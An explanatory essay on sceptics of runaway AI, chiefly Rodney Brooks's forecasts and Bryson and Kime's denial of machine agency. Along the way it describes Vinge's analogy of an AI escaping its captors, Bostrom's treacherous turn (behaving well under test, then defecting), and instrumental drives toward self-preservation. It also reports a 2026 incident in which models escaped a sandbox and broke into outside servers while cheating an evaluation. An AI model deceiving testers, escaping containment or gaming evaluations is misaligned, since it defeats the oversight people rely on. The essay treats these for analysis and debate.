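# Sceptical positions on runaway AI: Rodney Brooks's critique and the argument that machines lack genuine agency

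## The runaway scenario and the kinds of agency in dispute

In artificial intelligence (AI), the runaway scenario is the prospect that machines will design better machines, each round faster or larger than the last, until people can no longer stop or correct the result. This repeated redesign is called an intelligence explosion. Its expected product is superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Many writers use "the singularity" for the supposed point after which such machines change the world beyond prediction. The idea of a runaway scenario is nearly as old as the electronic computer, and computer scientists have disagreed about it for most of that time.

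Some sceptics think the runaway scenario gets the timing wrong, and others think the whole scenario rests on a confusion about what machines are. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects machine intelligence to come slowly and thinks that people misjudge what machines can do. Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime hold that machines are artefacts, made by people for a purpose, and that people mistake them for moral agents. It is hard to say exactly what these writers deny without first breaking down the argument they are answering.

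### The argument in four premises

Versions of the argument differ in detail, but most of them come down to this:

1. People will build machines of at least human general ability.
2. Those machines will improve their successors faster than people can follow.
3. The resulting machines will pursue aims that conflict with human interests.
4. People will be unable to stop or correct them.

Premise 1 concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, defines an AGI as a system that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Sceptics often grant this premise in principle and disagree only about when AGI will arrive.

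Premise 2 is about speed relative to how quickly people can react. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish a soft takeoff from a hard one. In a soft takeoff, machines become far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to keep adjusting them. In a hard takeoff, a machine takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. The runaway scenario is a hard takeoff, or something close to one. Whether self-improvement would compound in this way is a separate question, with its own models and evidence.

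Premise 3 doesn't require malice. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a powerful machine that was merely indifferent to human survival could be enough for disaster. Part of the reason is instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. A machine whose only goal was to compute digits of pi, for example, would compute more of them with more hardware and none after someone switched it off. The other part is that nobody knows how to write down human values. A machine instructed to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains so that they preferred whatever was easiest to supply.

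Premise 4 then has to rule out the obvious remedy, which is to notice the trouble and pull the plug.

The scenario needs all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, should give the whole scenario about 41 per cent; at 50 per cent each, the figure falls to about 6 per cent. A sceptic can therefore make the scenario seem much less likely without refuting any premise. But the premises also support each other, since a fast explosion leaves less time for correction and so makes premise 4 easier to believe. Refuting premise 2 would rule out the runaway scenario but not a slower loss of control. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a world that hands over one decision after another to AGIs, which are obedient tools at first, until replacing them has become too difficult even if they stop obeying.

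### From Good to Vinge to Bostrom

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas on the subject). The British mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

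Good gave his better-known statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument includes premises 1 and 2, while premises 3 and 4 appear in the proviso, as something that might go wrong. Despite this risk, Good believed that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also thought, wrongly, that someone would more likely than not build it within the twentieth century.

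In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. Vinge argued that the machine Good imagined would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits. He described "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Fifteen years later, he stood by 2030 in an essay for *The Singularity*, a special report of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that also included essays by Zorpette and Horgan (2008). Vinge also wrote that if machine intelligence proved impracticable, hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work that kept it going, and nothing would ever "wake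 up".

Vinge's main contribution was to premise 4. He imagined a prisoner locked in a house, with only a thin data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. He thought that building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it plainly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Legal bans, he argued, would only ensure that someone else got there first. The weak point is that the prisoner wants to get out, and Vinge gives little reason to think that a machine would want anything of the kind. He relies on analogies with the way humans treat animals to show how bad things might get.

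The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to fill that gap in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lays out the central argument thesis by thesis. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's cognitive abilities are largely independent of its final goals, so a highly intelligent system may not have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis explains the prisoner's motive, since freedom and resources help with almost any goal. For premise 4, Betz lists the claim that an early superintelligence could bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. A reconstruction on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) emphasises being first, because the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other intelligence and so shape the future alone. On Betz's reading, the argument concludes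 that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome if an intelligence explosion occurs, and that such an explosion is a serious possibility.

Bostrom's best-known addition is the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, describes a future in which the public learns from decades of driverless vehicles and military robots that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a promising general system in a closed environment, find it cooperative, and release it. The system had behaved well because it was weak, and once it is strong it acts on its real goal. This can happen without a plot. A machine with the goal of making its sponsor happy would do so in ordinary ways, by being helpful and earning money, until it worked out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job more reliably. If Bostrom is right, good behaviour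 in tests is poor evidence of good behaviour later. This also makes his claim hard to test, because a machine that will turn behaves like a safe one until it does.

### Four senses of agency

This talk of goals and motives raises the question of whether a machine is an agent at all, and people who ask it often mean different things by "agent".

Functional agency is behaviour that reliably brings about some outcome in varied circumstances, regardless of how the system works internally. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had functional agency because it beat most human opponents however they played. Bryson and Kime point out in *Just an Artifact* (2011) that nothing in its program represented power or human society, except possibly the values it assigned to pieces and positions.

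Genuine agency means acting on beliefs, desires or purposes that are the system's own. A clear example is a person playing a board game against a machine, who plays because she wants to win and perhaps enjoys the feeling of power. Philosophers disagree about exactly what a machine would need to have genuine agency too.

A moral agent is a being that can be held responsible for what it does. In 1988 a program now known as the Internet worm spread across the network and disabled many computers, and the moral agent was the man who wrote it. Bryson and Kime explain in *Just Another Artifact* (1998) that he wanted copies running on as many machines as possible, but a mistake made the program multiply on single processors until they could do nothing else. They write that the program no more intended this than a bomb intends to destroy a city. They also regard responsibility as a role that society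 assigns, so people partly decide who or what can hold it.

A moral patient is a being to which others can owe something for its own sake. Many people would treat a conscious computer as a moral patient, since they think it would be wrong to unplug it. An infant is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. People also distinguish the two in their judgements. *Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* cites a study in which seeing agency in a being was the stronger predictor of holding it responsible, and seeing experience in it was the stronger predictor of thinking it could be wronged.

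The runaway argument, as its defenders now put it, requires only functional agency: a machine need not be conscious to gather resources. Bryson and Kime criticise the assumption of a richer kind of agency. They argue that people expect any intelligent system to desire power because people do, and human intelligence is the only kind they know well. This is a fair criticism of the machine villains of fiction and of Vinge's prisoner. It applies less clearly to instrumental convergence, which does not rely on claims about human nature. Bryson and Kime allow that someone could program a system to prefer actions that bring it more power or resources, and they mention Tierra, an artificial-life system in which programs compete for disk space and processing time. The remaining dispute is whether a capable machine would behave this way without being asked to.

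### Brooks, Bryson and Kime

Bryson and Kime open their 1998 paper with a story about a workshop on Darwinism and artificial intelligence, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired at Tufts University in March 1995. The participants included the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the sociologist Sherry Turkle. On the second day the group began to discuss a future in which intelligent machines made all the critical decisions and would inevitably decide that humanity was not worth supporting. When Brooks suggested that this might not happen, someone called him "conservative".

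Bryson and Kime do not name the speaker, and they tell the story as sceptics making a point, so it is weak evidence of what the field as a whole believed. They add that it was not an isolated event, and cite a lecture that Vinge had given at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the previous October. Still, the word shows that people in that room expected the hostile decision and regarded a man who thought it merely uncertain as cautious. At Tufts, Brooks doubted premise 3.

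According to a University of Manchester profile, Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984, directed its Artificial Intelligence Lab from 1997 to 2003 and the larger laboratory that succeeded it until 2007, and co-founded the robot maker iRobot. He accepts premise 1 in principle, because he thinks people are themselves machines, but he puts the date later than the enthusiasts do. He mainly disputes premise 2, because he expects machines to grow more intelligent gradually, over generations of products. He also rejects premise 4, because he expects people to build the same technology into their own bodies and stay ahead of the machines. Vinge had also thought that joining people to computers was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from scratch, but this did not reassure him.

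Bryson and Kime were both at the University of Edinburgh when they wrote the 1998 paper. By the time they published a revised version in 2011, Bryson was at the University of Bath and Kime gave an address in Zürich. Bryson is now Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School of Governance. They dispute premise 3. They consider the fear of ambitious machines making selfish decisions about their own growth exaggerated, and think the real danger is that the people who control AI will misuse it through carelessness or malevolence. They also reject the sudden break in premise 2, writing "There is no Singularity". They disagreed with Brooks too, and name those disagreements among the things that prompted the paper. Sotala and Yampolskiy file Bryson's position under "Little risk, no action needed", but "no action needed" fits badly because Bryson and Kime want people to audit AI systems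 as carefully as any other critical software.

### AI systems in late 2026

Vinge's window closes in 2030, and discussion has moved from chess computers to today's leading systems, large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Developers now run these models as "agents" that carry out long tasks with software tools. The programmer Simon Willison dates the change in his own work to November 2025. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), he recalls that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model he had used with its coding agent whose default result was generally right. A year later, Anthropic's newest general model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 89.3 per cent on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, but only 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, according to company figures reproduced in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In mathematics, thezvi's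 weekly newsletter *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, with a proof that a computer can check. This is one commentator's report, and it deserves some caution until other mathematicians have checked the proof. The question closest to premise 2 is how well such systems do AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, finds that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, from PYMNTS, reports that an OpenAI security model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It also reports that robots running a Google DeepMind model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production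 lines with a 96 per cent success rate.

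## Brooks's 2008 essay: gradual change and merging with machines

In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) answered believers in a singularity by arguing that powerful AI would not spring from a sudden technological "big bang", because it was already evolving together with people. The essay appeared in June 2008 in the same *IEEE Spectrum* special report as those by Zorpette and Horgan, and Vinge replied to it there. Some of it has held up well, especially his views on robot hands, but his reasons for expecting people to stay in control are much weaker.

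### People as machines

In *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, Brooks summarizes the essay as "We are all machines, and in particular we are all robots." He argues that a person is a very sophisticated machine because the human body consists of billions of biomolecules that interact according to the rules of physics and chemistry. If researchers learn the rules that govern the brain, they should in principle be able to reproduce them in silicon and steel. Brooks believed that the result would have real human-level intelligence, emotions and even consciousness.

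He had said much the same in his book *Flesh and Machines* (2002). *Flesh and Machines: The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks*, a hostile chapter about the book, criticises him for repeatedly asserting the point without arguing for it. The criticism has some force, because a brain could be made of molecules that obey physics and still work in a way that silicon copies badly. The neurobiologist Steven Rose raised a similar objection with Horgan, who was writing about plans to upload minds into computers. Rose suspected that brains also compute through genetic and hormonal processes, and he denied that a mind is only a set of algorithms that could be moved to another material. Brooks himself allowed that some essential aspects of intelligence might not lend themselves to computation, in which case the field would need a new conceptual framework.

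The runaway scenario depends little on this point, since a machine could have dangerous abilities without copying a brain. Intelligence, emotion and consciousness could also arrive separately, rather than together as Brooks pictures. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, writing in the same issue, expected that someone would eventually build a conscious machine, but thought it could be conscious without emotions or any contact with its surroundings.

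### A period instead of an event

Brooks considered the arguments for a singularity plausible but not certain, both the hopeful ones about life after death in a computer and the gloomy ones about war with machines. He expected the singularity to unfold over a period, with machines growing more intelligent one generation at a time from the mildly intelligent systems of 2008, driven by the usual economic and social forces. He strongly suspected that machines with recognisably human cognition and consciousness would not exist before 2030. Vinge, by contrast, thought that 2030, a year now close, was the latest likely date.

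Brooks accepted exponential growth. According to Lamis (2007), in *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, he used his 2007 talk in San Francisco to compare a robot cart of 1978, which took six hours to travel 20 metres, with Stanley, a Stanford car that completed a desert race in about the same time. Brooks worked out that the distance robots could travel in that time had doubled every two years. The race course was a little over 210 kilometres long, so the increase amounts to about 13 doublings, each of which would have looked like an ordinary improvement on its own.

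### Four abilities of children

Brooks wrote that any true AGI would need four basic abilities:

- the object recognition of a 2-year-old
- the language of a 4-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old
- the social understanding of an 8-year-old

He thought that building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100. Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* had already described the toddler's eyes and the 6-year-old's hands as Brooks's career goals around 2005, and Brooks again proposed four goals based on what children can do in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*. The abilities that people acquire earliest have been among the hardest to build into machines.

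Machines reached the language goal first. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks grants that large language models handle language and general questions better than anyone had expected so soon, though he adds that they still make things up. They have since gone well past anything a child could attempt. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. A 4-year-old learns to talk very differently, from people around her and about things she can see and touch. But Brooks listed abilities, not ways of acquiring them, so it seems fair to count this goal as met.

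Object recognition is nearly as advanced. In 2008, Koch and Tononi suggested testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description, and they thought that no machine came close. Today's models describe pictures routinely. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026), an article on the Stanford index, reports that leading models now equal or beat people at reasoning that combines text with images, but that one of the best models read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1 per cent of the time, against 90.1 per cent for people. Two-year-olds can't read clocks either, so the model hasn't failed Brooks's test, but the result shows that a machine can have some skills without others that usually accompany them in people. A better test of the toddler's ability would be to put a robot in an untidy room and ask it to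 find a half-hidden cup.

Social understanding is the hardest of the four to score. A language model can explain in writing why a boy who has broken his friend's toy is avoiding her, a question of the sort psychologists ask 8-year-olds, but a robot running the model might not know what to do in a playground. Asking whether people like dealing with the machine doesn't help much either. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Science*, in which people talked to an AI designed to agree with them. They preferred agreeable answers, even though the conversations left them less willing to resolve their conflicts and more convinced that they were right. Because the AI was agreeable by design, the experiment doesn't measure how much a model understands about people, but it is a good reason not to mistake pleasantness for understanding.

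### Why robot hands lag behind

Brooks's caution looks strongest on dexterity. The Stanford index gives very different figures for two benchmarks. ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%* (2026) reports that robots now succeed in 89.4 per cent of tasks on one simulated benchmark, up from 48 per cent in 2022. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka* puts the best result at 12.4 per cent on BEHAVIOR-1K, a more realistic set of 1,000 household tasks. ZDNet Korea presents the lower figure as a result from real homes, but BEHAVIOR-1K is also a simulation, and a real kitchen would probably be harder.

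Companies have filmed humanoids folding laundry, putting away toys and sorting parts in a BMW factory in South Carolina, according to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*. Such videos don't contradict the low score on household tasks. Brooks complains in the dexterity essay that humanlike robot hands can learn one task for a video and then generalise badly to anything else. He mentions a colleague's list of 15 tasks that any 8-year-old can manage, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off your own hand.

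The robot companies Figure and Tesla hope to close the gap by training humanoids on videos of people using their hands. They rely on end-to-end learning, in which a network learns how to get from the input to the desired output. This approach has already transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that in none of these cases did the network start from raw data. Speech engineers cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods that go back to the telephone network. Image networks copy a structure that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models use a vocabulary of some 50,000 word fragments, each converted into a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). In all three cases people had spent decades or centuries learning to record a signal so that someone else could make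 sense of it later, which nobody has done for touch.

Hands depend on touch to a surprising degree. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with anaesthetised fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long, although she can still see everything and feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive pressure receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and a video of the hand records none of what they detect.

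Brooks also suspects that the companies are teaching the wrong thing. Their systems learn which action to take in response to current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The success of language models is an awkward precedent for this argument. Brooks says researchers had long expected that a machine would need some experience of the world before it could master language, and the models managed without it. A reader commenting on the essay asked whether machines might likewise learn dexterity from enough video, but noted that the internet supplied a huge store of text and nothing comparable exists for dexterity. Another reader pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that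 she can't do many of the things that factory work and nursing require. When a third reader suggested other sensors, he said he had no objection, because he was criticizing training on ordinary video alone.

His claim is narrower than the title suggests, and he supports it well. The forecast he draws from it has much less support, because better artificial skin could change the outcome. He also has a commercial interest. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over the work.

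The wider field seems to have moved fastest in work that doesn't require hands. AI100, a Stanford project that assesses AI every five years, published its third report in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the report's 12 main conclusions. According to these, AI is transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development. None of the 12 is about household robots or robot hands.

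Brooks's list describes a robot that could live among people. A machine that designs its successors mainly needs to write code and run experiments on computers, which does not require the hands of a 6-year-old. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, came close to this point in the 2008 issue when he doubted that machines would ever match the human body, even if they became more capable intellectually. Clumsy robots could therefore delay Brooks's AGI for decades without delaying what premise 2 describes. They do count against premise 4, because a system without good hands would have to rely on people to build its chips and keep its power stations running.

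### From gradual arrival to retained control

If machines improve one generation at a time, people can find the faults in each generation before they build the next. This advantage over a machine that appears overnight is greatest for faults that show up early and that people have the resources to fix.

People also have to notice what is going on, and Brooks's own essay gives some reason to doubt that they would. He wondered whether some kind of AGI might already exist on Google's servers without anyone knowing. He had asked Peter Norvig, a senior scientist at Google, whether the company had seen unexpected properties emerging in its network, and Norvig said that it had not. Vinge took up the point in his reply. He thought that people could most easily dispute whether the singularity had happened if humanity and its networks became, in effect, one superhuman being. If Brooks and Vinge are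 right, a slow change could be harder to recognise than a fast one.

Vinge also thought that computers would be only briefly as smart as humans, because nothing would make them stop at the human level. He borrowed an image from the economist Robin Hanson, in which the tasks that only people can do were once a continent, but rising water had reduced them to a group of islands by the end of the 1900s. Vinge asked whether any of the islands was safe. This picture is compatible with the gradual change Brooks expects. Like Sotala and Yampolskiy's slow handover of decisions to obedient machines, it is frightening because nobody has to make a dramatic mistake.

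According to Smith, the AI100 panel concluded that few people had predicted five years earlier where AI would be in 2026, and that the public has had little say in how AI develops. Over those years, though, AI companies released their systems as a series of products, much as Brooks expected.

An incident in July 2026 fits his picture better, but only in part. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models when they escaped their isolated environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infobae reports that nobody had ordered this and that the models were trying to cheat in an evaluation. OpenAI confirmed the incident, so people had the chance to learn from it while machines were still far from superintelligent. But that chance came only after the isolation had failed, in a test meant to measure how dangerous the models were. Gradual progress gives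 people more chances to correct their mistakes, but whether they take them depends on how closely they are watching and how much they would lose by stopping.

### Merging with machines

Brooks's main reason for dismissing a takeover was that people and machines would merge. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) explains that reporters kept asking him whether clever robots would decide that people were useless. He had come to believe that robots would never take over, because there would be no people left, in the old sense, for pure robots to take over from. The 2008 essay repeats this argument and adds that people will enhance their bodies with sensory devices and prosthetics, while robots will acquire artificial parts made of organic material. Brooks thought this merger would probably come before any standalone superhuman intelligence. He also thought people would stay ahead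 of their machines by putting the same technology into their own heads and bodies.

These are two arguments, and they don't fit together very well. If there is no longer an "us", nobody is left to stay a step ahead. It also isn't clear why the disappearance of a purely biological humanity should be reassuring. A person with an artificial arm and a chip in her head could still lose control of a system that has no human part, and so could anyone who had refused the chip or couldn't afford it. Brooks needs the claim about staying ahead, which depends on how fast people can change their bodies.

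Brain implants change people slowly. In the same special report, Horgan wrote that surgeons had to insert electrodes through holes in the skull, at the risk of infection and brain damage. Monkeys had learned to move robotic arms with such implants, but Andrew Schwartz, one of the researchers who worked on them, said that no one had any idea how the brain encodes memories. Implants can improve, but each new version needs trials and then an operation for every person who wants it, whereas a company can copy a new AI model onto thousands of computers in a day.

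Brooks's own work contains the best evidence against him here. In lecture slides from about 2008, he calculated from data for 1950 to 2000 that the computing a dollar could buy grew by a factor of 1.45 each year. At that rate, a dollar buys about 41 times as much after ten years. But Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that machines that lift real loads can't shrink the way chips do, and that making them as small as possible might eventually cut their price to a quarter. He was arguing against the enthusiasm for humanoids, but the point also applies to artificial limbs, and a chip in the brain still has to work with neurons that get no faster.

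A defender of Brooks could reply that people can merge with machines without surgery. Vinge imagined a display in front of a person's eyes that combined internet search with mathematical tools and gave her something like a new intuition about her surroundings. By that standard the merger is already under way, since millions of people now do part of their thinking with a language model. But the person is the slower of the two, and she stays ahead only as long as she can judge what the machine proposes. Working with an AI also doesn't always make people behave better. Infobae describes a 2025 study in *Nature* in which people could hand a task to an AI and give it only a general goal, such as making more money. The share who acted honestly fell from 95 per cent to as low as 12 per cent.

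Sceptics and believers in the singularity share the idea that people may merge with machines. Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, predicted in 2005 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that human and artificial intelligence would merge. Vinge also took merging seriously, and both men thought it was a reason to expect the world to change beyond recognition soon.

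Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey discusses merging as one of several ways enhanced people might keep up with AGIs. They worry that competition would reward those who gave up the human traits that slowed them down, so people might keep pace with machines only by ceasing to care about what they had wanted to protect. Brooks came close to describing this outcome in *Flesh and Machines*, but he found it comforting. In a passage reproduced in Stanford University's *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, he wrote that nobody need worry about mere robots, because "We will be taking over from ourselves".

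## Performance, competence and the record of Brooks's forecasts

Brooks has another reason for calm. He thinks that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it understands everything a person would need to understand to do the same, and then worry about what this imaginary machine will do next. He has made forecasts based on this view, many of them with dates, so readers can check how well it predicts events.

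### The chess program and the baby

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) uses "performance" to mean doing one task well and "competence" to mean the general understanding that a person who did the task would have. In people, good performance is a fairly reliable sign of competence. For example, a stranger who gives clear directions in a city can probably also recommend somewhere to eat. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Brooks as saying that everyone uses such cues to estimate how well a person might do at something different. Brooks thinks these estimates go badly wrong when people make them about machines.

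Brooks's first example is chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2015 dozens of laptop programs had higher ratings than any human ever had. These programs searched a huge tree of possible moves and replies, and scored the positions with rules of thumb. They could give no reason for preferring a move except that it led to a part of the tree where the opponent had worse options. A human player can teach someone else why certain types of move are good, but the programs could help a learner only as practice opponents. They didn't know that they were outsmarting anyone, that the game was called chess, or what playing was. Brooks concluded that making such programs stronger brought nobody closer to competence in chess.

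His second example comes from deep learning, in which a network with many layers of simple units learns from large numbers of examples. One such network had labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, as a person would have, and few researchers would have expected this from a machine five years earlier. But the network could only give each pixel a probability of being part of a baby, whereas a person can see that the baby fills the middle quarter of the picture and that pixels at opposite edges can't both belong to it. The network might have learned to detect patches that looked like eyes and patches that looked like feet, but it hadn't learned where feet can be in relation to eyes, so it could have labelled a collage of body parts as a baby. It was also useless for working out where a robot should reach to pick the baby up or change its nappy.

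Brooks thought that fears of runaway AI came from the same mistake. He compared them to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives would arrive soon. He was more cautious about the future of deep learning. It builds on an older learning method, backpropagation, and researchers had taken thirty years to get from one to the other. During that time, many of them had been sure that backpropagation had no future.

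### Seven errors

Two years later, Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and what it would do to jobs. He listed seven mistakes behind it:

1. Overestimating and underestimating: people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run.
2. Imagining magic: nobody knows the limits of a technology that is far enough from anything that exists, so nobody can refute a claim about it.
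3. Performance versus competence.
4. Suitcase words: Minsky's name for words such as "think" and "learn", into which people pack many different meanings.
5. Exponentials: people assume that rapid growth will continue, although it can stop when it meets a physical limit or when nobody has a reason to pay for more.
6. Hollywood scenarios: people picture a superintelligence arriving in a world that is otherwise just like today's.
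7. Speed of deployment: people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works.

Inverse, a news site, illustrated the second error by imagining Johannes Gutenberg with an Amazon Kindle. Gutenberg would know nothing about batteries, so he might assume it could display its words for ever, as a printed page does. This is a good objection to Vinge's certainty that his fast-thinking prisoner would escape, but it also applies to confident claims about what machines in the distant future will be unable to do.

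Brooks illustrates the seventh error with a change that faced no technical obstacle. In 1996 engineers defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, because the old one was going to run out of addresses. Brooks notes that 99 per cent of traffic still used the old system in 2014, although his own rules of thumb implied that everyone would be using the new one by about 2010.

In Business Process Incubator's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, a repost of a version of the essay that appeared in *MIT Technology Review*, Brooks names the singularity among the "things that are not going to happen". His list of prediction errors doesn't establish that, because people can reach a true conclusion through faulty reasoning. Brooks had also relied on an exponential himself when he compared the robot cart of 1978 with Stanley. His criticism of particular forecasts is stronger. When one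 story predicted that robots would reduce the number of people in a certain kind of job to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years, he pointed out that no robots were then doing that job and that there had been no realistic demonstrations.

### How to test for competence

Some of what Brooks includes in competence can be tested by giving the machine other tasks. If a person who can label a photograph can also point to the baby in it, a machine that can label the photograph but can't point to the baby lacks something, and asking it to point will show this. Other parts are harder to test. Brooks says that the chess program doesn't know it is playing, and no list of tasks would settle that to everyone's satisfaction.

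A fair test of the first kind would start with a task, list the other things a person who could do that task could also do, and then test the machine on all of them. The list has to be written before the testing starts, because otherwise a sceptic can add a new item every time the machine passes, and an enthusiast can leave out whatever it fails.

By this standard, machines can now do much of what the 2015 essay said they could not. Software that outlines each object in a picture is now common, and a language model can explain in general terms why a chess move is good. Brooks (2026) responds to the second achievement in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, where he argues that a language model has learned which word is likely to come next, so it produces "something that sounds like an answer". The first time he used ChatGPT, he wanted to adapt a compiler, a program that turns code into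 instructions for a processor, to Apple's new chips. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions with plausible function names, but the functions did not exist, and it apologised when he asked for the documentation. He also mentions lawyers and judges who have put invented precedents into their documents.

These failures are real, but in the same scorecard Brooks praises the "rapid evolution" of coding assistants, which no longer cause programmers the trouble he had. These assistants are still language models, so predicting the next word doesn't prevent a better-trained and better-supervised model from getting functions right, even if it explains why ChatGPT invented them. Brooks attributes the improvement to specialisation and to the controls that companies build around their models. He calls coding a "narrow" field, but it is the one in which a machine would have to excel to improve its successors.

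Brooks's distinction between performance and competence works better for machines that have to move about. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, blocked busy junctions. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm this. The cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late. Brooks had seen a smaller failure outside his house the month before. A delivery truck was unloading on a steep street, with a nine-foot load sticking out at the back, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks stood in front of it each time. He says any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers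 through a large city every day, so this is a clear case of good performance without the understanding people would expect to go with it.

Humanoid robots can dance, somersault and bounce off walls, but Brooks says their makers have practised and optimised each routine for particular floors and walls. No humanoid can find its way around a cluttered house it has never seen before, as a child of three or four can. He explains the gap with two terms he defined in 1991, "situated" and "embodied". A situated robot responds directly to the world around it rather than to an abstract description. An embodied robot also has a body whose actions immediately change what it senses. He thinks companies now train robots as though they were characters in a video game, and so ignore the forces and inertia that affect a real body.

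Language models often fail in surprising ways. One model could reason about pictures but often misread clocks. So Brooks is right that nobody should infer one ability from another without checking. But he has often gone on to say that the missing ability will take decades to arrive, which doesn't follow.

### A lizard in thirty years

Brooks made his boldest claims about timing in November 2014, when Bostrom's book had set off a public argument about AI. In an essay on Robohub, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that if researchers were spectacularly lucky, they would have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, and robots that used it would be useful tools. By "intentionality" he meant having intentions and wants.

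Brooks thought the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company, might be the most intentional robot then in use. It came out to clean on schedule, found its way around rearranged furniture, and circled over a dirty patch until it no longer detected the sound of dirt in its suction system. But it treated a person like any other obstacle and had no concept of a house.

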